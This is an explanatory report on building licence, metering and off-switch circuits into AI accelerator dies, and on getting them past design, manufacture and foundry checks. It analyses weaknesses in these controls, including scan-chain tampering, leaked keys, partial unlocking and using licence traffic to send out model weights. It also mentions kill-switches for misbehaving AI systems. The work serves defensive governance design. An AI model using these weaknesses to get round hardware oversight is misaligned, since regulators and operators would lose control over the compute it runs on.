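# Building governance features into the logic die of AI chips: tamper resistance and the chips left out

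## What an AI accelerator is made of and who makes each part

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in a neural network, many of them in parallel. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA, but Google, Amazon and others design their own. Developers train the most capable AI models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, which has led governments and researchers to ask whether AI could be governed partly through the hardware. A governance feature is a function inside the chip that lets someone other than its owner check or limit what the chip does. It might show which country the chip is in, or stop it from computing once a licence has run out.

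Proposals differ on where to put a governance feature. The most durable place is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, because an owner cannot unplug part of a die. The drawback is that only dies designed with the feature will ever have it.

### The parts

An AI accelerator, commonly called a "chip", is an assembly of several pieces of silicon, often from different companies. The logic die, or compute die, does all the main arithmetic. In a large accelerator it is about the size of a postage stamp, and some accelerators have more than one. Next to it are stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the numbers the logic die needs next. Training a large model depends as much on moving numbers as on multiplying them, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the logic.

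The logic die and memory sit on a thin base, often a slab of silicon called an interposer, with wiring far finer than any circuit board's. The interposer rests on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a board. Together these parts make up the package, which goes onto a circuit board beside power regulators and small controller chips. The boards go into servers. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled system.

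These layers matter for governance because they differ in how easily an owner can access or replace them. A repair shop can swap a board, and a well-equipped laboratory can take a package apart, but nobody can replace the logic die with something else and still have the same accelerator.

### Who makes them

NVIDIA is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it buys wafers from foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and it names two, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

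The full chain is longer, and Marciniak (2026) follows it from design software to data centre in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. The firms in this table come from that survey.

| Stage | What the firms supply | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Software for circuit design and checking; ready-made circuit blocks | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA; Arm for processor cores |
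| Accelerator design | The complete circuit layout, plus firmware and software | NVIDIA, AMD; Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei for their own services; Broadcom and Marvell for custom chips |
| Factory equipment | Machines that print, etch and inspect wafers | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA |
| Logic fabrication | Finished wafers of logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC at selected advanced processes |
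| Memory | HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging and test | Logic and memory joined in one package | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung |
| Boards and servers | Working machines | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wiwynn, Wistron |

Some companies do several of these steps. Samsung designs chips, fabricates logic, makes memory and packages the parts together. TSMC fabricates logic dies and also does the most sought-after packaging, so a die may stay with one company from bare silicon to finished package.

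### One chip, from layout to server

Engineers at a fabless company start a new accelerator by describing in code what its circuits should do. Design software turns that description into logic gates and then into a layout, a set of geometric shapes for every layer of the die. The company buys some blocks, such as memory interfaces, and designs the rest. It then runs long rounds of simulation, because mistakes are much more expensive to fix later. Engineers would add any governance feature on the die during this design stage, as another block in the layout.

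At tape-out, the company releases the finished layout for manufacture. The layout determines the mask set, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print every copy of the design. TSMC makes masks as one of its services. Any later change to the circuits requires new masks for at least some layers and another pass through the factory.

The foundry then builds up the circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. It shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etches or deposits material where the pattern allows, then repeats this with the next mask. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Marciniak, citing the OECD, reports that semiconductor production takes more than a thousand process steps and that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A wafer holds a few dozen large dies.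 All dies made from the same masks have the same circuits, so a feature is on every one of them if the designer included it in the layout and on none otherwise.

Machines then test each die on the wafer by touching fine probes to it. The manufacturer scraps the dies that fail, or switches off their faulty regions and sells them as lesser products. After a saw separates the dies, a packaging plant mounts the good ones on the interposer with the HBM stacks. NVIDIA uses TSMC's process for this, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Packaging used to be a cheap final step, but for accelerators it now limits how many chips the industry can ship. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, a market forecast from the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month.

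After another test, the package goes to a contract manufacturer, which mounts it on a board and builds the server. The chip's designer writes the firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip) and the drivers that let the server's software use the chip. The buyer, often a cloud company, installs the server in a data centre, and from then on the people with physical access to the chip are the buyer's employees.

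### What counts as a governance feature

The policy literature mostly uses the term hardware-enabled mechanism. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, defines these mechanisms as "secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware" that help to restrict use or verify compliance. The paper describes three examples. In a location check, the chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply puts an upper limit on its distance from each server. A bandwidth limit caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer can run models but cannot link enough chips to train a very large one. An offline licence is a signed permission for a set amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or stops.

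Companies already use this kind of hardware. Apple's phones use a secure component to block unauthorised operating systems, and Google uses one to confirm that the chips in its data centres have not been tampered with. CNAS also cites a bad precedent, the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency product with a built-in back door that officials could use to access private data. Foreign buyers will bring up the Clipper chip when they are asked to accept a governance feature.

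A feature can sit in four places:

- on the logic die, usually as a security block, a small circuit that stops part of the chip from working without a valid licence;
- in added hardware, such as an extra chip on the package or board, or a device on the network cable;
- in firmware, which on many accelerators must have the manufacturer's signature before the chip will run it;
- in software on the server, which the owner can normally change at will.

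Real proposals combine firmware with on-chip circuits. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), which introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms", centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and any required licence was current. The firmware contains the detailed rules, which the manufacturer can change after sale, and the circuits prevent the owner from running other firmware. The report suggested starting with firmware updates on exported chips and hardening the silicon in later generations. It found that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips already had many of the necessary components, but that commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

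### Export control and international agreements

Proposals for governance features come from two policy problems. The older one is export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, and the restrictions depend on knowing where chips end up. CNAS argued in its 2024 working paper that officials could not reliably find out who holds a chip after export. In one reported case it cited, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days, but investigators can take years to expose one. This kind of smuggling would be much harder if chips could prove their rough location or stopped working unless their licence was renewed.

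Governance features might also help chip sellers commercially. Officials cannot tell a harmless buyer from a smuggler, so export rules cover every buyer of chips above a performance threshold, which costs sellers money. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government began to require licences for its H20 chip in April 2025, and described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 fiscal year. Features that separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones might let governments relax these blanket rules. The Commerce Department invited ideas along these lines in October 2023, and members of Congress have since taken up location checks in the Chip Security Act. Checks still rely on people, and NVIDIA's February 2026 licence to sell small numbers of H200 chips to China requires an inspection in the United States before each shipment.

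The other problem is verifying compliance between states. If governments agree to limit the training of dangerous AI systems, each will want evidence that the others are complying, but none will want to open its models and data to rivals. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that without such evidence each side may suspect the others of cheating and race ahead, even if all would prefer to hold back. Their report covers mechanisms that document computing use, such as a signed record of how much a training run used, and mechanisms that enforce a limit.

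*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification mechanisms on the chip, four include kill-switches, and three include licensing through firmware. In most of these proposals, governance features on the chip would reduce the number of inspectors needed, and an agreement could begin without these features. An exporter has less choice about using them, because it cannot count on sending inspectors to a smuggler's data centre.

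### Why attention turns to the foundry

Both uses need the feature on nearly every relevant chip, and the structure of the industry makes that easier to achieve. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. High-end data-centre AI chips also accounted for less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for accelerators need not cover the chips in cars or washing machines.

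More companies are designing accelerators as cloud providers develop their own, but most of their designs still go to one manufacturer, TSMC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), which uses TrendForce data, reports that TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025.

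These percentages measure revenue from foundry work of every kind, including phone processors and display drivers, so they aren't a direct measure of accelerator production. Production of advanced logic is more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC fabricates almost all of it, and that CoWoS packaging has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. TSMC's share is lower when the market is defined more broadly. Zeng forecast 44% for 2026, counting companies that manufacture their own chips. TSMC's technical lead is also not absolute. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) has Intel and Samsung both bringing chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, but a designer unhappy with TSMC's terms might turn to either company.

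That move would be hard for now. TrendForce reports that demand for AI chips has kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked, and no rival has nearly that much capacity to spare. CNAS concluded in January 2024 that because a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, only those countries would have to coordinate for all such chips to have governance mechanisms. SMIC has a small share, but it is based in China, which is outside that group.

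A law telling TSMC to put a governance circuit into every AI chip would be a mistake, because a foundry manufactures chips that its customers design. TSMC's *Company Profile* describes an "exclusive focus on manufacturing its customers' products", and in 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers. To add a circuit, TSMC would have to alter a customer's layout, find room for the circuit, connect it to the parts it is meant to control and repeat the customer's checks. TSMC could offer a ready-made block, since it already sells design support alongside masks and packaging, but the customer would still have to build the block into its own chip.

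In these proposals, a participating foundry is one that a law or an agreement binds to make AI accelerators only if they have the required feature. The designer engineers the feature, and the foundry refuses to make chips that lack it, so the foundry needs some way to check the layouts it receives. How much control this gives a government depends on which chips have the feature and on whether someone with the chip, a laboratory and plenty of time can defeat it.

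## Designing a governance circuit for the logic die

A designer needs to know what a governance feature must do, because different functions place very different demands on the silicon. Published proposals cover four: proving the chip's identity or location, metering its computation, limiting its connections to other chips, and stopping it when it has no current licence. If a rule requires "a security mechanism" without naming the function, designers will probably choose the cheapest one.

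### What each function needs from the silicon

Identity needs the least circuitry. The chip stores a private key, a unique secret number, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. A location check uses the same key, because the chip must sign its timed reply to each server's challenge. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, the owner must not be able to read the key. An owner who copied it into a second chip could leave that chip in an approved country to answer the challenges and ship the original elsewhere.

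NVIDIA already fuses keys into its H100, the data-centre GPU that much of this literature uses as its example. The chip also has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 governance mechanisms from an engineer's point of view and reports that location checks could run on this hardware with new software.

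A meter is a counter whose reading the chip can sign, and the hard choice is what to count. O'Gara and colleagues list candidates including uses of the arithmetic units, bytes moved to and from memory, bytes exchanged with other chips, energy, and clock cycles. Regulators write their thresholds in arithmetic operations (the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ for a training run), so counting arithmetic is the most direct. Cycles are easier to track and harder to falsify, but they keep accumulating while the chip waits for data, so a cycle meter overstates the work of an inefficient user. The meter must keep its total through a power cut, or the owner could reset it by unplugging the chip. Each meter covers only one chip, so to add up a training run, an auditor has to know which chips took part, and a dishonest developer could leave some out.

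Limiting connections takes more new hardware. In one version, the manufacturer pairs a fixed set of chips that exchange data at full speed with each other and only slowly with anything else. In another, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and accepts connections only up to a cap that a regulator can raise or lower. Enforcing either version probably requires encrypting all data that leaves the chip as fast as the links can carry it. The H100 has encryption circuits for PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server, but NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster connection between GPUs, would probably need them too. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so the scheme has to let engineers swap in replacements.

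The benefit of that work is shrinking. Ansari cites research that spreads large training runs across sites using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

A licensing scheme needs a licence, a meter that uses it up, and a throttle that slows the chip when nothing is left. The die therefore needs a copy of the issuer's public key that the owner cannot alter, a way to reject old licences, and a meter that the owner cannot separate from the throttle. Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock functions on Intel's chips, is a commercial precedent.

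Identity and metering only produce evidence, and an owner who stops providing it can keep computing. Connection limits confine such an owner to small clusters. A licence requirement stops the chip altogether when it has no valid licence, which is why most of the detailed circuit design has been for licensing.

### Petrie's security block

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed public design for a licence circuit on the logic die. Petrie had earlier proposed licensing through firmware on the security hardware that chips already have, which gives a skilled attacker a single target. The newer design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the die, each of which checks its own licences and controls its own piece of the chip's ordinary logic.

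1. The chip powers on. Each block sets its usage allowance to zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number that it will use once. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing wavers with electrical noise.
3. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, probably by way of the owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries acting under a treaty.
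4. The authoriser signs each nonce with its private key. The signed message is the licence.
5. The chip returns each licence to the block that generated the nonce, and the block checks the signature with the authoriser's public key.
6. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
7. The allowance falls by one for every operation that passes through the block. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

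The allowance is measured in operations, so a chip that is powered on but idle does not use it up. On a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz, a block on a path in constant use would pass about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a day. A 47-bit counter, which is a tiny circuit, can hold that number.

Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted. The wiring that collects nonces and returns licences needs no special protection, and a microcontroller already on the chip could do the job. If someone alters a message in transit, the signature check fails and the allowance does not change.

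This makes the block a dead man's switch, like the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline and shielded in an unknown building. With a dead man's switch, the authoriser only has to stop signing. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis by Forzani (2026), a trusted outside monitor instead sends an encrypted 64-byte trigger, and the module disables or throttles the GPU. That suits an operator who wants to cut off a misbehaving AI system in its own data centre, but a smuggler would block the trigger.

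Setting the allowance to zero at power-on matters most for stolen chips. A thief can hardly move a server without unplugging it, so the chip loses any allowance it had left. Honest owners must also get a new licence from the authoriser after every restart. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt a data centre, and emergency routes such as sending the messages by satellite or carrying them on a storage device. A data centre that lost its power and network together would need one of those routes to start again.

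Petrie puts the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern, so an inspector who confirms the key on a few dies has good evidence about the rest. The key could instead be written after manufacture into antifuses, tiny elements that a manufacturer can set once, but then someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. An attacker gains nothing by extracting the key, because it is public.

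A public key wired into the die can't be updated, so if the matching private key leaks, whoever has it can license every chip made from those masks. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Giving a new batch its own wired-in key means changing at least one mask or building several keys into each block at the start, so a government that wants separate keys should say so before tape-out.

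The block also has to control something the chip cannot work without. Petrie's examples are addition logic and the switches that route data around the chip. The smallest version contains a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Without a licence, packets stop moving. He would put the blocks in parts of the chip where signals have time to spare, so that they don't slow the clock, and place the security transistors beside the ones doing useful work, so that cutting out the security transistors risks damaging the others.

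Choosing which logic the blocks control needs more care than this suggests. Accelerators consist of many copies of the same units, and a die sold with its faulty regions switched off still works, which weakens Petrie's argument that a fault in any part of the chip would make the whole computation faulty. If each block controlled only its own arithmetic unit, an attacker who defeated a tenth of the blocks might gain a tenth of a working chip. Putting the blocks on shared paths, such as the routes between memory and the arithmetic units, would prevent this partial gain. Petrie does call for an audit of the layout to confirm that every path for computing or moving data runs through several blocks.

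He would also mix several kinds of block on each chip, so that one mathematical or engineering flaw could not unlock all of them:

- A block without a random number generator combines its own serial number with a licence counter in antifuses. Daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 antifuse bits.
- A block without public-key cryptography shares a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser, because a future quantum computer could break the usual public-key schemes.
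- A block without any cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also has, and each licence must reveal 50 that the nonce picks out. Petrie estimates that after about 100 licences an attacker would have seen half the bits at worst and would need about a year of guessing, at one guess a second, to forge the next licence.

He gives the area of the shared-key version as 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process. That area would fit only a few dozen gates, so the figure is probably a mistake and the version still needs a proper estimate.

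### The arithmetic of the blocks

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie uses ECDSA, a long-established signature scheme, and cites a compact implementation of just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors. Rounding up to 40,000 leaves a little room for the random number generator and the allowance counter. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, adding 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion.

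Accelerators have grown since the H100. NVIDIA's Blackwell, in wide use in 2026, has roughly 200 billion transistors across two dies, so 10,000 blocks would make up 0.2% of them. Keeping the same density, one block for every 8 million transistors, would take 25,000 blocks and bring the share back to 0.5%. Petrie treats shares of the transistor count as shares of the area, but memory cells pack more tightly than logic, so the blocks would probably take up somewhat more of the die than their transistor count suggests.

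The estimate of 40,000 transistors per block is the weakest number here. Ansari thinks it leaves little room for the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned to include: cryptography that takes the same time whatever the data, detectors for sudden voltage changes, and random masking of the values inside the circuit. Ansari does not offer a replacement figure, but the total would remain a small share of the chip even if the estimate were far too low. If a hardened block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take 5% of an H100 or 2% of a Blackwell. A designer could also use 1,000 hardened blocks and return to 0.5% on the H100, but an attacker would then have a tenth as many blocks to defeat.

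Petrie expects the greater burden to fall on physical design, the stage when engineers place circuits and route the wires between them. Thousands of extra blocks on busy paths complicate that work, and a flaw in a block could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working.

The traffic is larger than the paper states. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes each time it renews its licences. Petrie gives about 10 kilobytes, which would fit a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. He notes that this output may worry the owners of air-gapped data centres, which have no outside network connection, and the corrected figure makes that concern more serious. A cluster of 100,000 chips renewing twice a day would send out 32 gigabytes daily. Nonces and well-encrypted data both look random, so a security officer could not tell by inspecting the stream whether it contained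 only nonces. If someone subverted the collecting logic, they could send out a terabyte of stolen model weights in about a month, compared with more than a year at Petrie's figure. Longer licences would cut the traffic in proportion.

To show that nonces will not repeat, Petrie estimates how many licences an attacker could have collected. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day, and five years, and gives the result as 36 × 10¹², but the product is 3.65 × 10¹². His total is right for 10,000 blocks per chip, so he seems to have switched between the two block counts, which would also explain the traffic figure.

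The conclusion holds either way. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit nonces, and the chance that a fresh one matches any past licence is about 10⁻²⁶ with 1,000 blocks per chip and 10⁻²⁵ with 10,000. An owner can draw fresh nonces by restarting the chip, but even if all 10 billion blocks on a million chips drew one every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about one in six million. These figures assume that the random number generator works properly, which is why Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in each block.

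### One auditable processor on the die

A security block can stop a chip but cannot distinguish a training run from a weather forecast, a distinction that a treaty might require. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules only if they can be sure no credible effort would get around them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the hardware this would take.

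The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work, checks it against a set of rules, and signs a certificate if the work complies. A secure enclosure around the hardware reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response. Because the checking happens locally, a developer could show a rival government the certificate without revealing the model. The rules are software, and the processor accepts new ones only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved them.

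Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor, including network cards and plug-in boards. They expect that building it into the accelerator itself would give the best security and access to data. An attacker would have great difficulty altering signals that never leave the main die. The processor would also be on the same masks as the rest of the accelerator, so nobody could divert chips from the factory before it was added.

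The processor would need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, cryptography that leaks nothing through timing or power use, and enough speed to check real work. One proposed check is to repeat the calculations of a single streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an NVIDIA GPU. Blackwell has 192 of these, so the processor would need about half a percent of the whole chip's computing power. If silicon area scales with computing power, it would take up about the same share of the chip as 10,000 security blocks would of an H100. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI developers would accept 1 to 2% in extra cost under ordinary conditions and 5% if regulations required it, so the processor might fit the budget but leave little for the enclosure.

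A guarantee processor is attractive because outsiders could inspect it. It is small compared with a GPU and does not need to be as fast, so its designer could publish the layout without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using processors from different manufacturers that check one another's results. This works on a circuit board but not on a single die, because one foundry makes the whole die.

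### Reusing what is already there

The least expensive approach is to rely mostly on circuits the chip already has. According to Ansari, who draws on a RAND Corporation report, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over NVLink and PCIe, and power use. RAND suggested adding logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence. Petrie and Aarne point to the 10 to 40 small processors that NVIDIA reportedly builds into each GPU. Some make up the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and can access everything on it, including the memory controllers.

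Ansari rates this as the weakest approach against a determined opponent, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Outsiders would also find it hard to check because NVIDIA's processors are proprietary. A foreign government would have to trust the company's firmware and, indirectly, the US government.

| | Distributed security blocks | Guarantee processor | Existing counters and processors |
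|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data about the workload | Almost none; each block counts its own operations | Broad, if the designer puts it on the main data path | Broad; the management processor can reach the whole GPU |
| Auditability | The block is simple, but auditors must check thousands of placements | Good; one separate block with a design the maker could publish | Poor; the hardware and firmware are proprietary |
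| Single point of failure | None on the chip; the authoriser's private key is one | The processor and its enclosure | The management processor and the key that signs its firmware |
| Design effort | Small circuit, laborious to place in each new accelerator | A new processor, its connections and an enclosure | Mostly firmware, which only the chip's maker can write |

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. That seems right for reporting but leaves out smuggling. Smugglers have no interest in certificates, so for chips that may reach them, thousands of separate locks are more useful than one processor with good information.

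A designer could also combine a guarantee processor with security blocks. Petrie and Aarne describe a firmware scheme in which the authoriser renews a chip's licence only after receiving evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. The processor could supply that evidence, and the security blocks could enforce the licence. Someone who compromised the processor could lie about the work but would still need the authoriser's signature to keep the chip running. This combination takes the most silicon and design time.

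### What anyone has built

As of late 2026, no one appears to have reported fabricating a chip with any of these governance circuits. Ansari, citing a review by Barnett and colleagues, reported in April that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. Chip companies seldom announce test chips, however, so some may exist that have not been made public. Petrie and Aarne mention one working flexHEG prototype, but it monitors an accelerator's power use from outside.

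The closest working hardware comes from outside the governance literature. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a gate between a processor and a small AI accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. Normally, software starts a job by writing values into the accelerator's control registers, and the accelerator runs whatever job they specify. The gate controls the only route to those registers. A separate authority encrypts each approved job with a sequence number, and the gate checks the whole job before releasing any of it. It then writes the registers itself and marks the approval as used. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

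This is good evidence that a circuit can hold back an accelerator's work until it has checked a cryptographic approval, with little loss of speed. It is much weaker evidence that the circuit would stop an owner who tries to defeat it, because El-Hadedy set physical attacks aside and assumed that trusted parties control the gate's key and its reset. A reset erases the gate's record of used approvals, whereas resetting one of Petrie's blocks leaves it with an allowance of zero and a new nonce. The gate also contains a secret key, which Petrie's main design avoids. An FPGA prototype cannot show how thousands of blocks would affect the timing and layout of a large accelerator.

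This section gives Ansari's ratings for the functions and designs it covers. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means there is no clear way to build it yet. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location check in software, using existing chip security | Near-term |
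| Location check in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Signed statements (attestation) from existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state with the chip in hand | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Verification by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch in the silicon, including Petrie's blocks | Requires R&D |
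| Limits on connections between chips, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Everything that Ansari rates as deployable today, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies' billing records, works without a new circuit. Yet five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or latency, which Ansari considers speculative when built into the chip.

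Off-switches and guarantee processors are both rated "requires R&D", but off-switches need less of it. Engineers have already built the separate parts of Petrie's block, including compact signature checkers and ring-oscillator random number generators. They would still have to assemble the parts with proper defences, lay the block out in a current manufacturing process and place it on live data paths. Laying out one hardened block would replace the disputed figure of 40,000 with a measured one, without needing a whole accelerator or NVIDIA's help.

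## Getting the circuit into production and proving it is there

A security block is useful to a regulator only once it is in accelerators that customers buy. The block goes through the same production steps as every other circuit on the chip, and at each step someone can connect it wrongly or leave a way around it, by accident or on purpose. Many of these faults do not affect how the chip runs, so nobody will notice them unless they check for them.

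### From module to tested chip

Petrie expects a security block to reach the designer as an IP block, a ready-made circuit module. The designer's engineers would place thousands of copies in the code that describes the chip, then connect each copy to the clock, the message network and the logic it should control. A wrong connection is easy to miss. If the wire for the stop signal leads nowhere, the chip works normally with or without a licence, so the mistake shows up only when someone tests the chip without one.

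Design software can also strip out protection. It merges duplicate circuits to save space, but some duplicates in Petrie's block are deliberate, such as several counters that hold the same allowance so that altering one is not enough. Engineers have to tell the software to keep these. The standard check at this stage compares the chip's logic before and after this processing. It would miss merged counters because one counter gives the same answers as three, so someone also has to count the counters in the processed design.

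Physical design comes next. On a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz, a signal has about two-thirds of a nanosecond to get from one storage element to the next, and a security block in its path uses up part of that time. Timing software lists every path that is too slow. Engineers can redesign the path, slow the whole chip down, or move the block somewhere with more time to spare. Moving the block is the easiest fix when a deadline is close, but it can leave an important path uncontrolled. An auditor therefore has to examine the layout after the last timing fix.

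Before manufacture, engineers simulate the chip, mostly to confirm that it does what customers want. For a governance feature, they also need to test that the chip does not work with no licence, an old licence, or a licence meant for another chip. Some of these tests need a shortcut, because a simulator running a million cycles a second would take four years to use up one day's allowance. Engineers will probably add a test mode that starts the allowance near zero, and they have to make sure nobody can use that mode on a finished chip to set the allowance high.

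A security block is small enough for formal verification, in which software proves that a statement holds for every possible input. Engineers could prove, for example, that the controlled logic never runs while the allowance is zero. The proof would cover only that block and the logic attached to it, so it would miss any path that has no block. Simulation is a poor test of the random number generator, because its randomness comes from electrical noise that logic simulators leave out.

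Petrie's main design wires the authoriser's public key into the die, so the key has to be final by tape-out. Engineering teams usually develop with a test key, and many people may have access to its private half. If the test key reaches the masks by mistake, any of those people can license the chips and the real authoriser cannot. The mistake will be discovered when a chip first rejects a genuine licence, after the foundry has paid for the masks and printed wafers.

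Before making the masks, the foundry distorts the shapes in the layout to compensate for the way light blurs at this scale, so an outsider cannot simply compare a mask with the file the customer sent. The foundry's inspection machines compare each mask with the distorted data. This reveals accidental defects but would miss a change that an insider had made to the data.

When the first wafers come back months later, the designer's engineers find out whether the blocks work. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading-edge AI GPU at more than $500 million for a 5-nanometre process, with projections above $700 million at 3 nanometres and below. Because so much money is at stake, designers often give a new circuit a hidden switch so they can turn it off if it proves faulty. A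 governance block with such a switch is of little use, but without one, a bug in the block could make the whole chip unsaleable. Before design work starts, regulators should decide whether to allow the switch. They might allow it on prototypes if the factory permanently disables it before chips are sold, but then someone would also have to account for every prototype.

Factory testing creates another way to tamper with the circuit. Test equipment finds manufacturing faults using scan chains, which link the chip's storage elements so that a tester can read or write any of them. The allowance is stored in one of those elements, so anyone with access to the scan chain could set it to a large number. The designer can keep the security blocks off the scan chain and have them test themselves, or the factory can permanently disconnect the chain after testing.

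The factory also gives each chip its identity key at this stage. A secure computer can generate the private key for the tester to write into the chip's fuses, or the chip can generate its own and report only the public half. Generating it on the chip is safer because no copy exists elsewhere. The company running the tester may be the foundry, a packaging firm or a contract manufacturer, and a dishonest employee there could copy keys, write the same key into two chips, or report good dies as scrap and sell them. A duplicate key would be exposed if two chips responded with the same identity from different places. Someone would notice missing dies only by reconciling the records of keys issued, chips shipped and chips destroyed.

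Petrie's main block needs no secret loaded, but some of his alternative blocks share secrets with the authoriser. He proposes that the factory write these secrets inside a trusted facility. If each chip had 1,000 blocks holding 10,000 secret bits each, the authoriser would have to store about 1.25 terabytes of secrets for every million chips. Anyone who stole these secrets could forge licences for those blocks.

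### What a foundry could check

Under a foundry mandate, the customer would submit the layout at tape-out with proof that it contained an approved block, and the foundry would run its checks and either order the masks or refuse the job.

The simplest check is to search the layout for the block. If the block comes as a fixed arrangement of shapes, software can find and count the identical copies. If it comes as code, the design software will arrange each copy differently and mix its transistors with those of neighbouring circuits. Petrie wants some of this mixing because it makes the blocks harder to cut out, and he suggests producing several physical layouts from the same code. But mixing also makes the blocks harder for the foundry to recognise. A reasonable compromise would be a handful of fixed layouts, each including the logic that the block controls, so that the foundry has only a few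 patterns to look for.

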